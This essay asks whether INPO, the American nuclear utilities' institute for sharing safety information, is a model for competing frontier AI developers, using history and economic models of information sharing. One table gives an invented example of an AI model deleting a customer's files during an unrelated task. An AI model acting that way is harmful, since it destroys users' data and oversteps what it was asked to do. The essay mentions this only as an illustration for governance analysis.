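# Regulated monopoly and competition as conditions for sharing safety information: nuclear utilities and AI developers

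## The nuclear institute, the utilities that formed it, and the argument about AI

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private, non-profit organisation through which the companies that run American nuclear power plants inspect one another and share what they learn from malfunctions and mistakes. Electric utilities founded it in December 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It has no legal authority over its members, yet they admit its inspectors, accept its grades and pay its costs. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance have looked to nuclear power for models because the few companies that train the most capable AI systems might also learn from one another's failures before a serious accident. One objection is that the utilities of 1979 were regional monopolies that did not compete for each other's customers, whereas AI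 developers do compete and so have reasons to keep their weaknesses to themselves.

### Three Mile Island and the call for self-policing

The accident began before dawn on March 28, 1979, in the plant's second reactor. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure, then stuck open. An indicator in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, and another instrument led them to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The top of the core was uncovered and about half of the fuel melted, though the containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material.

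Two weeks later President Jimmy Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, delivered on October 30, 1979, blamed the accident mainly on "people-related problems and not equipment problems". The magazine Physics Today used the words "people-related problems" in the headline of its news report, *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the commissioners found that Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, had trained its control-room operators to the standard of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, but they judged the standard itself "shallow".

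A utility could therefore obey every training rule and still be unprepared. The Kemeny Commission concluded that stricter federal rules would not be enough and that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". It asked for independent evaluations of plants and a systematic review of operating experience at every plant, with a communications network to get the results quickly to whoever needed them. It suggested that the "recently created" INPO or a similar body could do this, so the utilities had evidently decided on their institute before the commission finished. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) dates INPO's formal founding to two months after the Kemeny report. The 2011 commission, also presidential, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico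 spill.

### How INPO collects and circulates information

In 2011 the oil spill commission counted 26 utilities with 104 reactors at 66 sites, all subject to INPO's inspections. INPO's own account, dated January 2025 and published in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* in May 2026, lists 22 members, a budget of about $110 million, mainly from members' dues, and a staff of about 375, about 305 of them permanent and the rest on loan. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

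Plant evaluations are the centre of INPO's work. In 2011 a team usually had about twenty members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were industry employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks analysing data that the plant had sent ahead and two weeks on site, where it watched operations, maintenance and training, including the operators' performance in simulator exercises. It spent another week writing up the findings and perhaps one more reviewing them with INPO's president. The interval between visits was about 17 months in 1991, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress. By 2011 the interval was 24 months, and it is still about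 two years. Since 2014 INPO has also monitored plant data continuously between visits, and station managers now receive a summary of their performance twice a quarter.

INPO borrows many people for this work. Its chief executive told the oil spill commission in August 2010 that some 13,000 experts had taken part in the reviews over the years, as World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO expected about 650 peers for short assignments in 2025 alone. Each of them sees another company's plant from the inside and takes home whatever seems worth copying, so much of INPO's sharing happens without any exchange of documents.

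INPO shares lessons from particular events separately. In 1991 its staff screened events at all plants for significance, under a programme called the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, and sent members a report on any that could recur elsewhere. In one example from GAO, NRC staff were drafting a notice in February 1990 about a type of low-pressure relief valve that three plants had fitted with badly adjusted nozzles. INPO then sent out its own report on the valve, and the NRC dropped its notice as superfluous. The NRC dropped about twelve notices for this reason in two years, while issuing some 90 a year. GAO objected because the public could read NRC notices but not INPO's reports. By 2011 INPO was posting such lessons on a private website after removing the plant's name.

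According to GAO's study, much of the factual information about these events was already public, because the NRC requires its licensees to report them and makes the reports available. INPO withheld its evaluation and analysis. So a utility that told INPO about a malfunction was often giving its peers facts that federal law already required it to disclose.

INPO shares its performance grade for each site with a smaller audience. It holds a conference for chief executives each year, usually in November. In 2011, according to the oil spill commission, the institute's president gathered only the heads of the 26 utilities in a private room and disclosed every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, between 40 and 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant had earned a 4 had to explain himself on the spot. A 5 meant operational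 problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the plants that had earned a 1 and congratulated them.

INPO can press harder when embarrassment fails. From December 1984, its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where employees had been sleeping on the job. Unsatisfied with the company's answers, INPO scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant shut. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a recovery plan, a panel of industry executives that INPO had convened condemned it as seriously flawed, and in 1988 several of the company's top managers lost their jobs. Under its present policy, INPO can escalate from talks with a member's chief executive to its board of directors and finally to suspension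 of membership. INPO's ratings also affect what the industry's mutual insurer charges each plant.

INPO's procedure gives each kind of information its own audience:

| Information | Who receives it | Limits on its use |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from an event at one plant | All members, through a private website | INPO removes the name of the site |
| Evaluation report on a plant | The utility concerned and the mutual insurer | Members may not distribute it outside their organisations |
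| Performance rating | The assembled chief executives of the member utilities | INPO publishes no grades |
| Failure to comply with federal rules | The NRC, from the utility or, if the utility stays silent, from INPO | None: the utility must report it |

Members must also use what they learn to improve their operations, not to gain a competitive advantage, and they are to avoid bringing INPO documents into litigation. The exchange excludes some information, including the details of a particular plant's evaluation, the performance of individual employees and data about power markets. INPO considers these protections essential because it believes plant staff speak frankly only if they trust others to use their words privately and constructively. It has said so throughout its history, including the years when hardly any member faced a competitor. Candour evidently carried risks for monopolies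 too, though those risks came from outsiders such as litigants, regulators and the press.

The safety record since 1979 is good. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible output in a year. By 2010 the figure was around 91 per cent, and automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven per reactor a year to none at the average plant. In its account of 2025, INPO reports a median above 93 per cent on a related measure of availability, but also a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024. These figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to INPO, since the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident and every operator gained decades of experience. The oil spill commission wrote only that INPO appeared to have helped. It also recorded a complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that some inspections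 lacked rigour and that an inspectorate funded by the industry has a conflict of interest.

At the NRC's panel discussion *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), held in March, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, nonetheless cited the reactor fleet's performance and INPO's part in sustaining it as reasons for confidence in changes to the NRC's own programmes. Camacho reports that those changes include a plan for fewer NRC inspections. The changes make it more important to know what INPO's success depends on.

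### The franchise and the price of electricity

Most of the utilities that founded INPO were regulated monopolies. Each held a franchise, the sole right to sell electricity to homes and businesses in its territory, and in return accepted a duty to serve everyone there at prices that a state public utility commission set. (A few nuclear operators, such as the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, belonged to governments and followed other rules, but they too had territories.) The commissions used cost-of-service regulation, which starts from the total revenue that a utility needs in a year:

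revenue = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating cost covers fuel, wages and upkeep. Depreciation spreads the cost of plant and equipment over their working lives. The rate base is the value of the capital investors have put into serving customers, less the part already depreciated. The allowed return is the percentage the commission lets investors earn on the rate base. Dividing the revenue by expected sales gives the average price.

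Suppose two neighbouring utilities, North and South, each spend $400 million a year on operations, $100 million on depreciation and $80 million on taxes. Each also has a rate base of $2 billion, on which its commission allows a return of 10 per cent, or $200 million. Each therefore requires $780 million in revenue, which on sales of 13 billion kilowatt-hours means a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. South now learns from North's engineers how to avoid unplanned shutdowns, and its operating cost falls to $335 million. At the next review, South's commission lowers its revenue to $715 million and its price to 5.5 cents. North's customers cannot buy from South, so North still sells 13 billion kilowatt-hours, collects $780 million and earns $200 million for its investors.

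If customers had been free to switch utilities and a tenth of North's had left for South, North would have lost $78 million a year in revenue as a result of helping.

The formula still left utilities with some pressure to save money. Prices stayed fixed between reviews, so a utility could keep any savings for a while and had to absorb any overruns, and a commission could refuse to let it charge customers for spending that the commission thought imprudent. The Kemeny Commission warned that utilities might hold back new safety measures if rate-setting bodies delayed adding the cost to the rate base or refused to add it, and it asked state commissions to weigh the consequences for safety. A monopoly utility could therefore have a financial motive to neglect safety, but it had no competitive motive to hide safety knowledge from neighboring utilities.

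The utilities of 1979 also faced some competition. They competed for investors, so a reputation for poor management could raise their borrowing costs. They traded bulk power with their neighbours, and a utility whose plant ran well could sell its surplus to one whose plant had broken down. A town could decline to renew a utility's franchise and set up a municipal utility instead. Some utilities fought such takeovers hard. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that the Otter Tail Power Company had broken antitrust law by refusing to supply or transmit wholesale power to towns that wanted to replace it.

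Technical rivalry was sharpest among the vendors that designed the reactors. Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox (which supplied the reactors at Three Mile Island) competed for orders and guarded their designs. The utilities were their customers and seldom owned the designs, so an operator could tell its peers how its crew had misread a gauge without giving away a reactor design. None of these forms of competition let a household buy power from a nuclear plant in a neighboring territory, but they show that an operator's reputation mattered commercially even under a monopoly franchise.

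### Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and computer programs and carry out tasks in many subjects. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Proposals for regulation usually define these developers by the scale of their work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would cover only developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that international governance would need to cover five to ten companies, fewer than the number of INPO members.

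As businesses, AI developers look much less like utilities. They have no service territories, no commission sets their prices, and customers can usually switch to another company's model. A developer also designs the models it operates, combining two roles that the nuclear industry mostly kept apart. It therefore holds both trade secrets like a reactor vendor's and a record of mishaps like a plant operator's. An engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival AI company, as INPO's peer evaluators do at a plant, might find it hard to learn about the mishaps without also seeing the trade secrets.

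### The argument against INPO as a model

The objection to using INPO as a pattern for AI runs as follows:

1. The utilities that formed INPO did not compete with one another for customers.
2. Telling other utilities about its weaknesses therefore cost a utility little.
3. INPO depended on that low cost.
4. Frontier AI developers compete on secret methods and on speed, so telling rivals about their weaknesses would cost them a great deal.
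5. INPO is therefore a poor model for AI.

The whole chain is hard to attribute to any one author on AI. The nearest official statement of it concerns oil. In 2011 the oil spill commission warned that fear of exposing proprietary information to competitors might make an institute like INPO harder to set up among offshore drillers. Michael Bromwich, who then headed the federal agency that regulated them, made the same point about inspections. The commission also cited nuclear power's fixed sites and small number of designs, the oil business's greater fragmentation, and executives' worry that joint safety work might expose them to antitrust claims. It still recommended a safety institute for the oil industry on INPO's basic principles, with protection for proprietary information, so it stopped well short of anything like step 5.

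*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), written by an employee of a company that underwrites AI risks, supports the first half of step 4 for AI. It lists an "existential race to capture market share" among the forces that distort developers' decisions. Trout's concern there is that competition skews what developers spend on research, not what they are willing to tell each other. He also argues that developers do too little safety research because some of the benefit spills over to other firms. The same list includes the harm that "an AI Three Mile Island" would do to the whole industry's reputation, which favours the comparison with INPO.

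Other authors think AI governance can learn from nuclear power. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation, and turn them into recommendations for national regulators and for AI industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that leading developers set up. The aviation lessons matter here because airlines, unlike regulated monopolies, compete for customers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes work on domestic safety regulation as "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven frameworks, including incident reporting. Not all of this optimism addresses the objection about competition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* finds the nuclear comparison appealing because training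 a frontier model takes scarce, costly and detectable hardware from a handful of suppliers. That is a reason to think governments could supervise developers, but it does not show whether developers would share safety information with one another.

The first of the five steps is close to a plain fact about American electricity in 1979, if "compete" means compete for retail customers. The second follows for what one utility told another, though candour could still do damage if it reached outsiders. The argument depends most on step 3, which is also the hardest to establish. The low risk of candour may have made INPO easier to start without being necessary. It was not enough by itself, because the utilities had the same protected territories before 1979 and kept largely to themselves.

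In the 2025 account, INPO credits the success of its self-regulation to six characteristics: the engagement of chief executives, a focus on nuclear safety, broad industry support, accountability, independence and confidentiality. It attributes the industry's continuing support to the recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others. INPO does not list freedom from competition, and it adds that plant operators still value the exchange now that some utilities compete in certain places. INPO is an interested party, and an organisation can easily overlook a condition it has always enjoyed. Still, if members cooperate because they believe they share a common fate, step 3 is wrong or at least overstated, and AI developers might have a similar reason to cooperate despite their rivalry.

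Dozens of companies, many of them startups with founders from Silicon Valley, are trying to bring new kinds of reactor to market. They provide a current test of the argument because they compete with one another as the old utilities did not. Camacho found that by April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. This is not clear support for step 3, because the reasons on record differ from the one that step gives. An adviser to one of the companies, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, attributed the reluctance to businesses questioning any overhead that does not directly add to profit, especially newcomers that have not yet seen INPO's benefits. Meanwhile eleven vendors had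 joined the supplier programme, including direct competitors such as Westinghouse, GE Vernova Hitachi, NuScale, TerraPower and X-energy, and seven more had signed non-disclosure agreements with INPO. Joining a supplier programme requires less of a company than opening its plant to a rival's engineers, so these vendors have not yet faced the exposure that the argument predicts they would refuse.

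## What a firm gains and loses by telling its rivals about a safety problem

The argument against using INPO as a model for AI developers assumes that utilities lost little by being open about safety and that AI developers would lose a lot. How much a firm loses depends on what it discloses. An account of a crew's mistake gives away far less than instructions for training a new AI model, yet firms could call either one safety information.

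### Five kinds of safety information

Firms might exchange at least five kinds of information under that name. The AI examples below are invented.

| Kind of information | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report: an account of something that went wrong or nearly did | How the crew at Three Mile Island came to cut back the emergency cooling | How a model deleted a customer's files while doing an unrelated task |
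| Hazard warning: notice of a weakness or threat that other firms may also face | INPO's 1990 report on relief valves with badly adjusted nozzles | Notice that a certain way of phrasing a request gets models to answer what they normally refuse |
| Safeguard method: a technique for preventing or detecting a failure | A simulator exercise that teaches crews to recognise a valve stuck open | A program that spots customers using a model to write malicious software |
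| Production method: know-how that makes the product better or cheaper | A work plan that shortens the shutdown for refuelling | A training technique that makes a model better at mathematics |
| Performance rating: a judgement of how well a firm manages safety | An INPO grade from 1 to 5 | An outside auditor's grade for a developer's security |

Near misses are important to incident reporting because they are more common than accidents and outsiders seldom hear of them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that AI developers share more information about incidents, including through collaborative channels. Public records contain only some of this information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI started, had more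 than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from systems already in use.

Kolt and colleagues propose a reporting scheme that treats these kinds of information differently. Developers would tell one another about harms and near misses (incident reports), dangerous capabilities (hazard warnings) and the measures they take against them (safeguard methods). Only governments would receive descriptions of training runs, including the model's architecture, data and training techniques (production methods).

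Safeguard methods are hard to separate from production methods because one technique can be both. Kolt and colleagues give the example of alignment techniques, which are ways of making a model behave as its developers intend. A model that follows instructions reliably is less likely to do harm, and it is also easier to sell. They do not specify precisely what developers should share with rivals and what they should share only with governments. Nuclear operators had the same overlap. A method for avoiding unplanned shutdowns reduces strain on safety systems and also lets the plant produce more electricity. A utility could share such a method without losing customers, but an AI developer may have to decide whether it would gain more by keeping a safeguard secret.

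### Which costs depend on competition

Disclosure can harm a firm in four ways. Rivals may copy a method, customers may leave, regulators or litigants may act on what they learn, and staff must spend time preparing the information and answering questions about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists several of these among the reasons companies keep quiet about cyberattacks. Companies fear breaking privacy or antitrust law, helping competitors, and a fall in sales or share price.

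When a rival copies a firm's method, the firm loses money only if the rival can use it to take the firm's business or force down its prices. A utility with a protected territory lost close to nothing this way. Customers can also leave only if they have another supplier, and a monopoly utility's customers had none unless their town set up its own electricity system, which happened occasionally. A company whose customers can change suppliers within days is far more exposed.

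A firm loses customers over a safety problem only if they hear about it, so the loss depends on who receives the information. An intermediary that firms expect to protect their information can instead expose it. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a dispute between Next Generation Software Services and the government-sponsored Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). The company had reported software weaknesses to CERT, and in 2003 it accused CERT of passing the information to third parties. It regarded some of them as potential competitors and broke off relations with CERT.

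Telling rivals about a safety problem can create legal risks for monopolies and competitive firms alike, and the risks may be worse for a monopoly. A state commission might have used a utility's frank account of an avoidable breakdown to disallow the repair bill as imprudent, which would have stopped the utility from passing the bill on to its customers. A fall in the share price can also hurt either kind of firm.

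Sharing safety information also takes staff time at both nuclear utilities and AI developers. A single report takes little, but a permanent exchange takes much more. INPO's budget is about $5 million a year per member.

### The condition for sharing

A firm gains by telling its rivals about a safety problem if

R + p × D > m + c + x

The terms on the left are benefits. R is the value of the lessons the firm receives in return, p is how much its disclosure reduces a rival's probability of an accident, and D is the spillover loss, which is what the firm would lose if the rival had that accident. D is negative if the firm would profit from the accident. On the right, m is the profit lost to copying, c is the profit lost because customers leave, and x is the expected cost of legal exposure. Staff time also belongs on the right, but it is small enough to ignore for a single disclosure.

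The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real firm. Dollar amounts are in millions. In every case R is 2, p is 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point), D is 1,000 and x is 0.5, so p × D is 1. The monopoly loses nothing to copying or departing customers. The competitor loses 1 from departing customers whatever it discloses, and another 50 if it reveals a production method.

| Firm and what it shares | R + p × D | m + c + x | Net gain | Net gain if R = 0 |
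|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, any kind | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Competitor, incident report | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Competitor, production method | 2 + 1 = 3 | 50 + 1 + 0.5 = 51.5 | −48.5 | −50.5 |

With these numbers, a firm shares an incident report whether or not it faces competition, though competition reduces its gain from sharing. Competition does stop it from sharing a production method. A competing firm would share the method only if disclosure cut its rival's accident probability by nearly five percentage points, about fifty times as much as the example assumes.

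The other kinds of information fall in between. A firm should lose little by sharing a hazard warning, since the warning need not name the firm that found the weakness and gives rivals little to copy. For a safeguard method, the decision depends on m. If c is still 1, the competitor shares the method when it would lose less than 1.5 in advantage and withholds it when it would lose more. A performance rating gives rivals nothing to copy, but c could be large, because a grade lets customers compare suppliers directly. The firms with the worst grades would lose the most by sharing them, though theirs are the grades rivals most need to know.

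The example gives both firms the same R, which probably overstates the monopoly's incentive to share. A regulated utility soon has to pass its savings on to its customers, so a lesson that cuts costs is worth less to its investors than to the owners of a firm that keeps the savings. The regulation that let utilities share with little loss therefore reduced part of the reward too.

### Reciprocity and free riding

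R belongs in the condition only if the firm would lose it by staying silent. If the firm would receive other firms' lessons without contributing its own, R no longer counts in favour of disclosure. In that case, shown in the last column of the table, the monopoly still gains by sharing, though by only 0.5, while the competitor now loses by sharing even an incident report. On these figures, only the competitor would need a promise of return to make sharing worthwhile.

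Economists say a firm free rides when it benefits from others' contributions without making any itself. The Congressional Research Service describes this problem in cybersecurity, where no mechanism rewarded companies for sharing information and competitors could use it without sharing their own. The American government had encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which collect and analyse reports of attacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified an ISAC. The survey does not show how much of this silence was due to free riding and how much to fear of exposure.

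Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that supply information should receive any. This would exclude a firm that supplies nothing, but a firm that supplies trivial reports and withholds the serious ones is harder to catch, because the others don't know what it has left out. INPO is less vulnerable to such withholding because it conducts inspections.

Gordon and colleagues show how free riding can destroy an exchange even between firms that both benefit from it. Their model has two firms, each of which chooses how much to spend on security so as to minimise

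P × L + own spending

L is the loss from a security breach and P is the probability of one. P falls as the firm spends more on security and as the other firm reveals more of its security work.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of security work that the other firm reveals is as good as a dollar of one's own. Suppose that firm A, left to itself, would spend 10 and firm B would spend 8, and that an agreement obliges each to reveal half its work. A now spends 8 and gets the benefit of half of B's spending, while B spends 4 and gets the benefit of half of A's:

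- A's protection: 8 + ½ × 4 = 10
- B's protection: 4 + ½ × 8 = 8

Both firms are as safe as before, at a combined cost of 12 instead of 18. (In the general version of the model a firm may end up less secure, because it cuts its own spending too far to be offset by what it learns, but its total expected costs always fall.)

If A breaks the agreement and reveals nothing, B has to go back to spending 8. A still learns from half of B's work, and that half is now worth 4, so A can cut its own spending from 8 to 6. A gains by staying silent because B does more when it learns less. But B now gets nothing in return for sharing, so even a small cost would make it stop. A would then go back to spending 10, while B would stay at 8. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to choose how much to reveal will reveal nothing.

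One suggested remedy is for the organisation running the exchange to charge each member for the losses that the others actually suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved well. Each firm would then care about the others' breaches as much as its own. To calculate the subsidy, the organisation would have to know how every member's spending affects its risk, which no real organisation is likely to know very precisely.

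The firms in this model do not compete. Gordon and colleagues assume that a breach at one firm has no effect on the other's profits, so that they can study what they call "more subtle barriers" to sharing. They add that a firm that profited from its rival's breach would have a further reason to keep quiet. Since sharing collapses in the model even without rivalry, monopoly utilities should also have been tempted to free-ride. On this account, their protected territories can't fully explain INPO, because something also had to keep members contributing.

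### What competitors reveal about their markets

Economists have spent longer studying when firms in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, would reveal to competitors what they know about market conditions, such as the strength of demand or their own costs. In these models, firms first decide what to reveal and then compete.

Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, considers two firms with private information about uncertain demand. Each firm decides how much of its information to put into a common pool, then sets either its output or its price. Vives finds that when the products are substitutes, each firm does best to conceal its information if they compete on output and to share it if they compete on price. When the products are complements, meaning that customers use them together, both results reverse.

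An example much simpler than his shows why. Two firms sell the same product at a price equal to A minus their combined output, and production costs nothing. A is either 90 or 150, with equal probability, and only the first firm knows which. If it keeps quiet, its rival produces 40 in either case. The informed firm produces 25 when demand is weak and 55 when it is strong, and its profit averages 1,825. If it reveals A, both firms produce 30 when demand is weak and 50 when it is strong, and the informed firm's average profit drops to 1,700. Its profit falls because disclosure leads the rival to produce more when demand is strong, which is when extra sales are most valuable.

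If the firms instead set prices, and each one's sales equal A, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, the informed firm's profit averages 3,312.5 when it keeps quiet and 3,400 when it tells its rival. A rival that knows demand is strong charges more, which lets the informed firm charge more too.

Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, reaches the pessimistic result for a wider set of cases. Her firms each observe an imperfect signal of demand, choose how completely to reveal it and then set their output. In the only equilibrium, no firm shares, however closely the signals agree. The result is different for information about a firm's own costs. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, finds that firms competing on output reveal everything about conditions specific to themselves and nothing about conditions common to all. Shapiro's 1986 article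 on the exchange of cost information also reaches a favourable result.

Raith (1996) brought almost all of these models into a single framework. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, a survey of the field, explain his results through two effects of disclosure:

- A firm that helps its rivals understand its own situation raises its expected profit, because they can predict what it will do.
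- A firm that helps its rivals understand their own situation gains if they respond in a way that softens competition, as in the example with prices, and loses if they respond as in the example with output.

When each firm already knows its own situation exactly, only the favourable effect operates and disclosure is profitable. Shapiro's result is a special case of this. When all firms face the same uncertain demand, both effects operate, and if the firms compete on output, one that discloses on its own loses more than it gains.

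A binding agreement to exchange information improves matters somewhat, since each firm also learns from the others. For the case of common demand, Raith finds that an agreement covering the whole industry is profitable if

ε / δ < 2 / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of firms, δ is how much a firm's own output lowers its price, and ε is how much a rival's output lowers it. The ratio ε/δ is 1 for identical products and close to 0 for very different ones. Two firms gain from the agreement if the ratio is below two thirds. With five firms it must be below one third, and with ten below about 0.18. An exchange is therefore harder to sustain when there are more rivals or their products are more similar. Smaller agreements may survive where an industry-wide one would not, since Currarini and Feri show that pairs of firms can gain by sharing even when the products are identical.

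Some of the gains from sharing information come from collusion. Clarke (1983) finds that firms competing on output never all want to share market information unless they may cooperate on strategy afterwards, which helps explain why antitrust authorities distrust such exchanges.

These results concern demand and costs, so they can't be used to predict whether a firm will report a near miss. They do suggest considering how the information would change the way a rival competes. Learning a production method makes the rival a tougher competitor, but learning how an operator misread an instrument probably has little effect on the rival's prices or output. A firm can therefore disclose that kind of mistake without much commercial harm, unless customers hear of it.

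### When competition encourages sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose apply this kind of analysis to information about computer security and get a result that seems to contradict the argument against INPO. They write that sharing is "more valuable when product substitutability is higher", that is, when customers switch more readily between the firms. This result follows from their model, but for a peculiar reason, and it depends on several conditions.

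In the model, two firms sell different but competing products. Each decides how much to invest in security and how much security information to reveal, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and then sets its price. When a firm reveals more, it risks a leak that drives away customers. It also helps its rival gain customers, who feel safer with a company that is learning from another's failures. But the rival responds to higher demand by raising its price, which lets the firm that shared raise its own. The firm reveals information up to the point where the benefit from higher prices equals the cost of possible leaks.

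If the loss from leaks is simply the square of the amount revealed, their equation for that point reduces to

s = (d × t × b₂) / (4 × b₁)

where s is the amount the firm reveals, t is its security investment and d is the strength of the boost to the rival's demand. The slopes b₁ and b₂ say how many sales a firm loses when it raises its own price by a dollar and how many it gains when its rival does. A larger b₂ means that customers switch more readily, and the firm reveals more.

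When b₂ is zero, the firms are local monopolists, as Gal-Or and Ghose note, and the formula gives s = 0. They do not discuss what monopolists would share, and their other assumptions exclude the case, but a monopolist has no price competition to soften, so in this model it has no reason to reveal anything. Monopoly utilities nevertheless built INPO. The model evidently leaves out their reasons for doing so, and its result is poor evidence that competition in general favours sharing.

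The result also requires d to be positive. If one firm's disclosure reduced demand for the other's product, neither would reveal anything. The result also requires that a rival's security investment not draw away too many of the firm's customers. Firms have less reason to share information that lowers a rival's cost per unit, because the rival can then cut its price. A cheaper way to check every answer a model gives would lower that cost, so an AI developer might withhold it but share a one-off improvement in its security.

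Competition here means how readily customers switch between firms, not how many firms there are. Gal-Or and Ghose find that larger firms share more because they spread the benefit over more sales, and they expect the incentive to be stronger in industries with fewer firms. Their analysis therefore does not imply that breaking up an industry would lead its firms to share more.

Even when firms share, they share less than would be best for society, because each ignores most of the benefit to its rival and to customers. An alliance that set the level of sharing to maximise its members' joint profits would choose more, and a public authority concerned with welfare would choose more still. Society's gain from such an alliance depends on its members not also fixing prices. Both firms reveal more when one commits first than when they choose at the same time, which suggests that a leading company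 could prompt others to share more by committing early.

The two security models disagree mainly because only one includes customers. Gordon and colleagues count only security costs, so a firm that reveals its security work only helps the other firm spend less. Gal-Or and Ghose add demand and prices, so disclosure can also benefit the firm that discloses. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether customers trust a whole industry more when its members exchange security information. Neither paper's results are based on data, and both papers call for empirical studies of real exchanges.

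### What the models leave out

Both security models treat information as a single quantity, so an incident report and a valuable technique differ only in amount. In the worked example, however, whether a competitor shared at all depended on the kind of information. Neither model can represent a firm that reveals every accident but none of its production methods.

The models also assume that firms tell the truth about whatever they choose to share. Gordon and colleagues describe a 1993 model by Ziv in which this assumption fails. Firms that compete on output want to understate their costs, so that rivals will expect them to produce a lot and leave them more of the market. They would all benefit from exchanging honest information, but each has a reason to lie unless some charge or penalty makes honesty more profitable. An AI developer reporting on its own safeguards would have a similar reason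 to exaggerate, and its rivals could do little to check.

Most of the oligopoly models assume that firms choose their sharing policy before they learn what they will have to reveal. A utility that joined INPO was in roughly this position, but a company deciding whether to report last week's accident already knows what it would reveal. Currarini and Feri note that when firms decide after learning this information, observers can draw conclusions from a firm's silence. If firms can prove good news, those with the best news will disclose it, observers will think worse of those that stay silent, and the remaining firms will face more pressure to disclose. This process can break down when observers are unsure whether a silent firm has anything to report, as is usually the case with near misses inside a company.

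The firms in the security models also interact only once. Real companies deal with one another for years, and INPO's chief executives meet every November, so a member that withholds information this year may receive less from the others next year. Repeated dealings could support more sharing than Gordon and colleagues predict, provided that the others can eventually detect who has withheld information. However, none of these models includes a race in which a secret is valuable because it gives its holder a few months' lead, so they may understate how much an AI developer would lose by disclosing one.

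Both models leave out D, which is their most serious omission for the comparison with nuclear power. Gordon and colleagues assume it is zero. Gal-Or and Ghose let customers react to what firms invest and reveal, but their model contains no accident that could turn the public or the government against a whole industry. A utility that believed another Three Mile Island could close its own plants had a reason to help its neighbours that neither model includes. In the worked example, D supplies a third of the benefit of sharing, and all of it once free riding has removed R. If D were −1,000 instead of 1,000, the competitor's benefit from sharing an incident report would fall from 3 to 1. Sharing costs 1.5, so the competitor would keep the report to itself.

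## Whether one firm's accident harms or helps its rivals

The best-known explanation of INPO, from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), rests on the loss a firm would suffer if a rival had an accident (D in the sharing condition). Rees, who studied how nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island, argued that the public and the government would judge every nuclear utility by the worst operator in the industry, so each utility's future depended on plants it did not own. He wrote that the industry united partly "in reaction to a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities" (quoted in *Changing Business as Usual*).

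Competing firms can also have a stake in each other's safety, if an accident at one harms the others more than it helps them.

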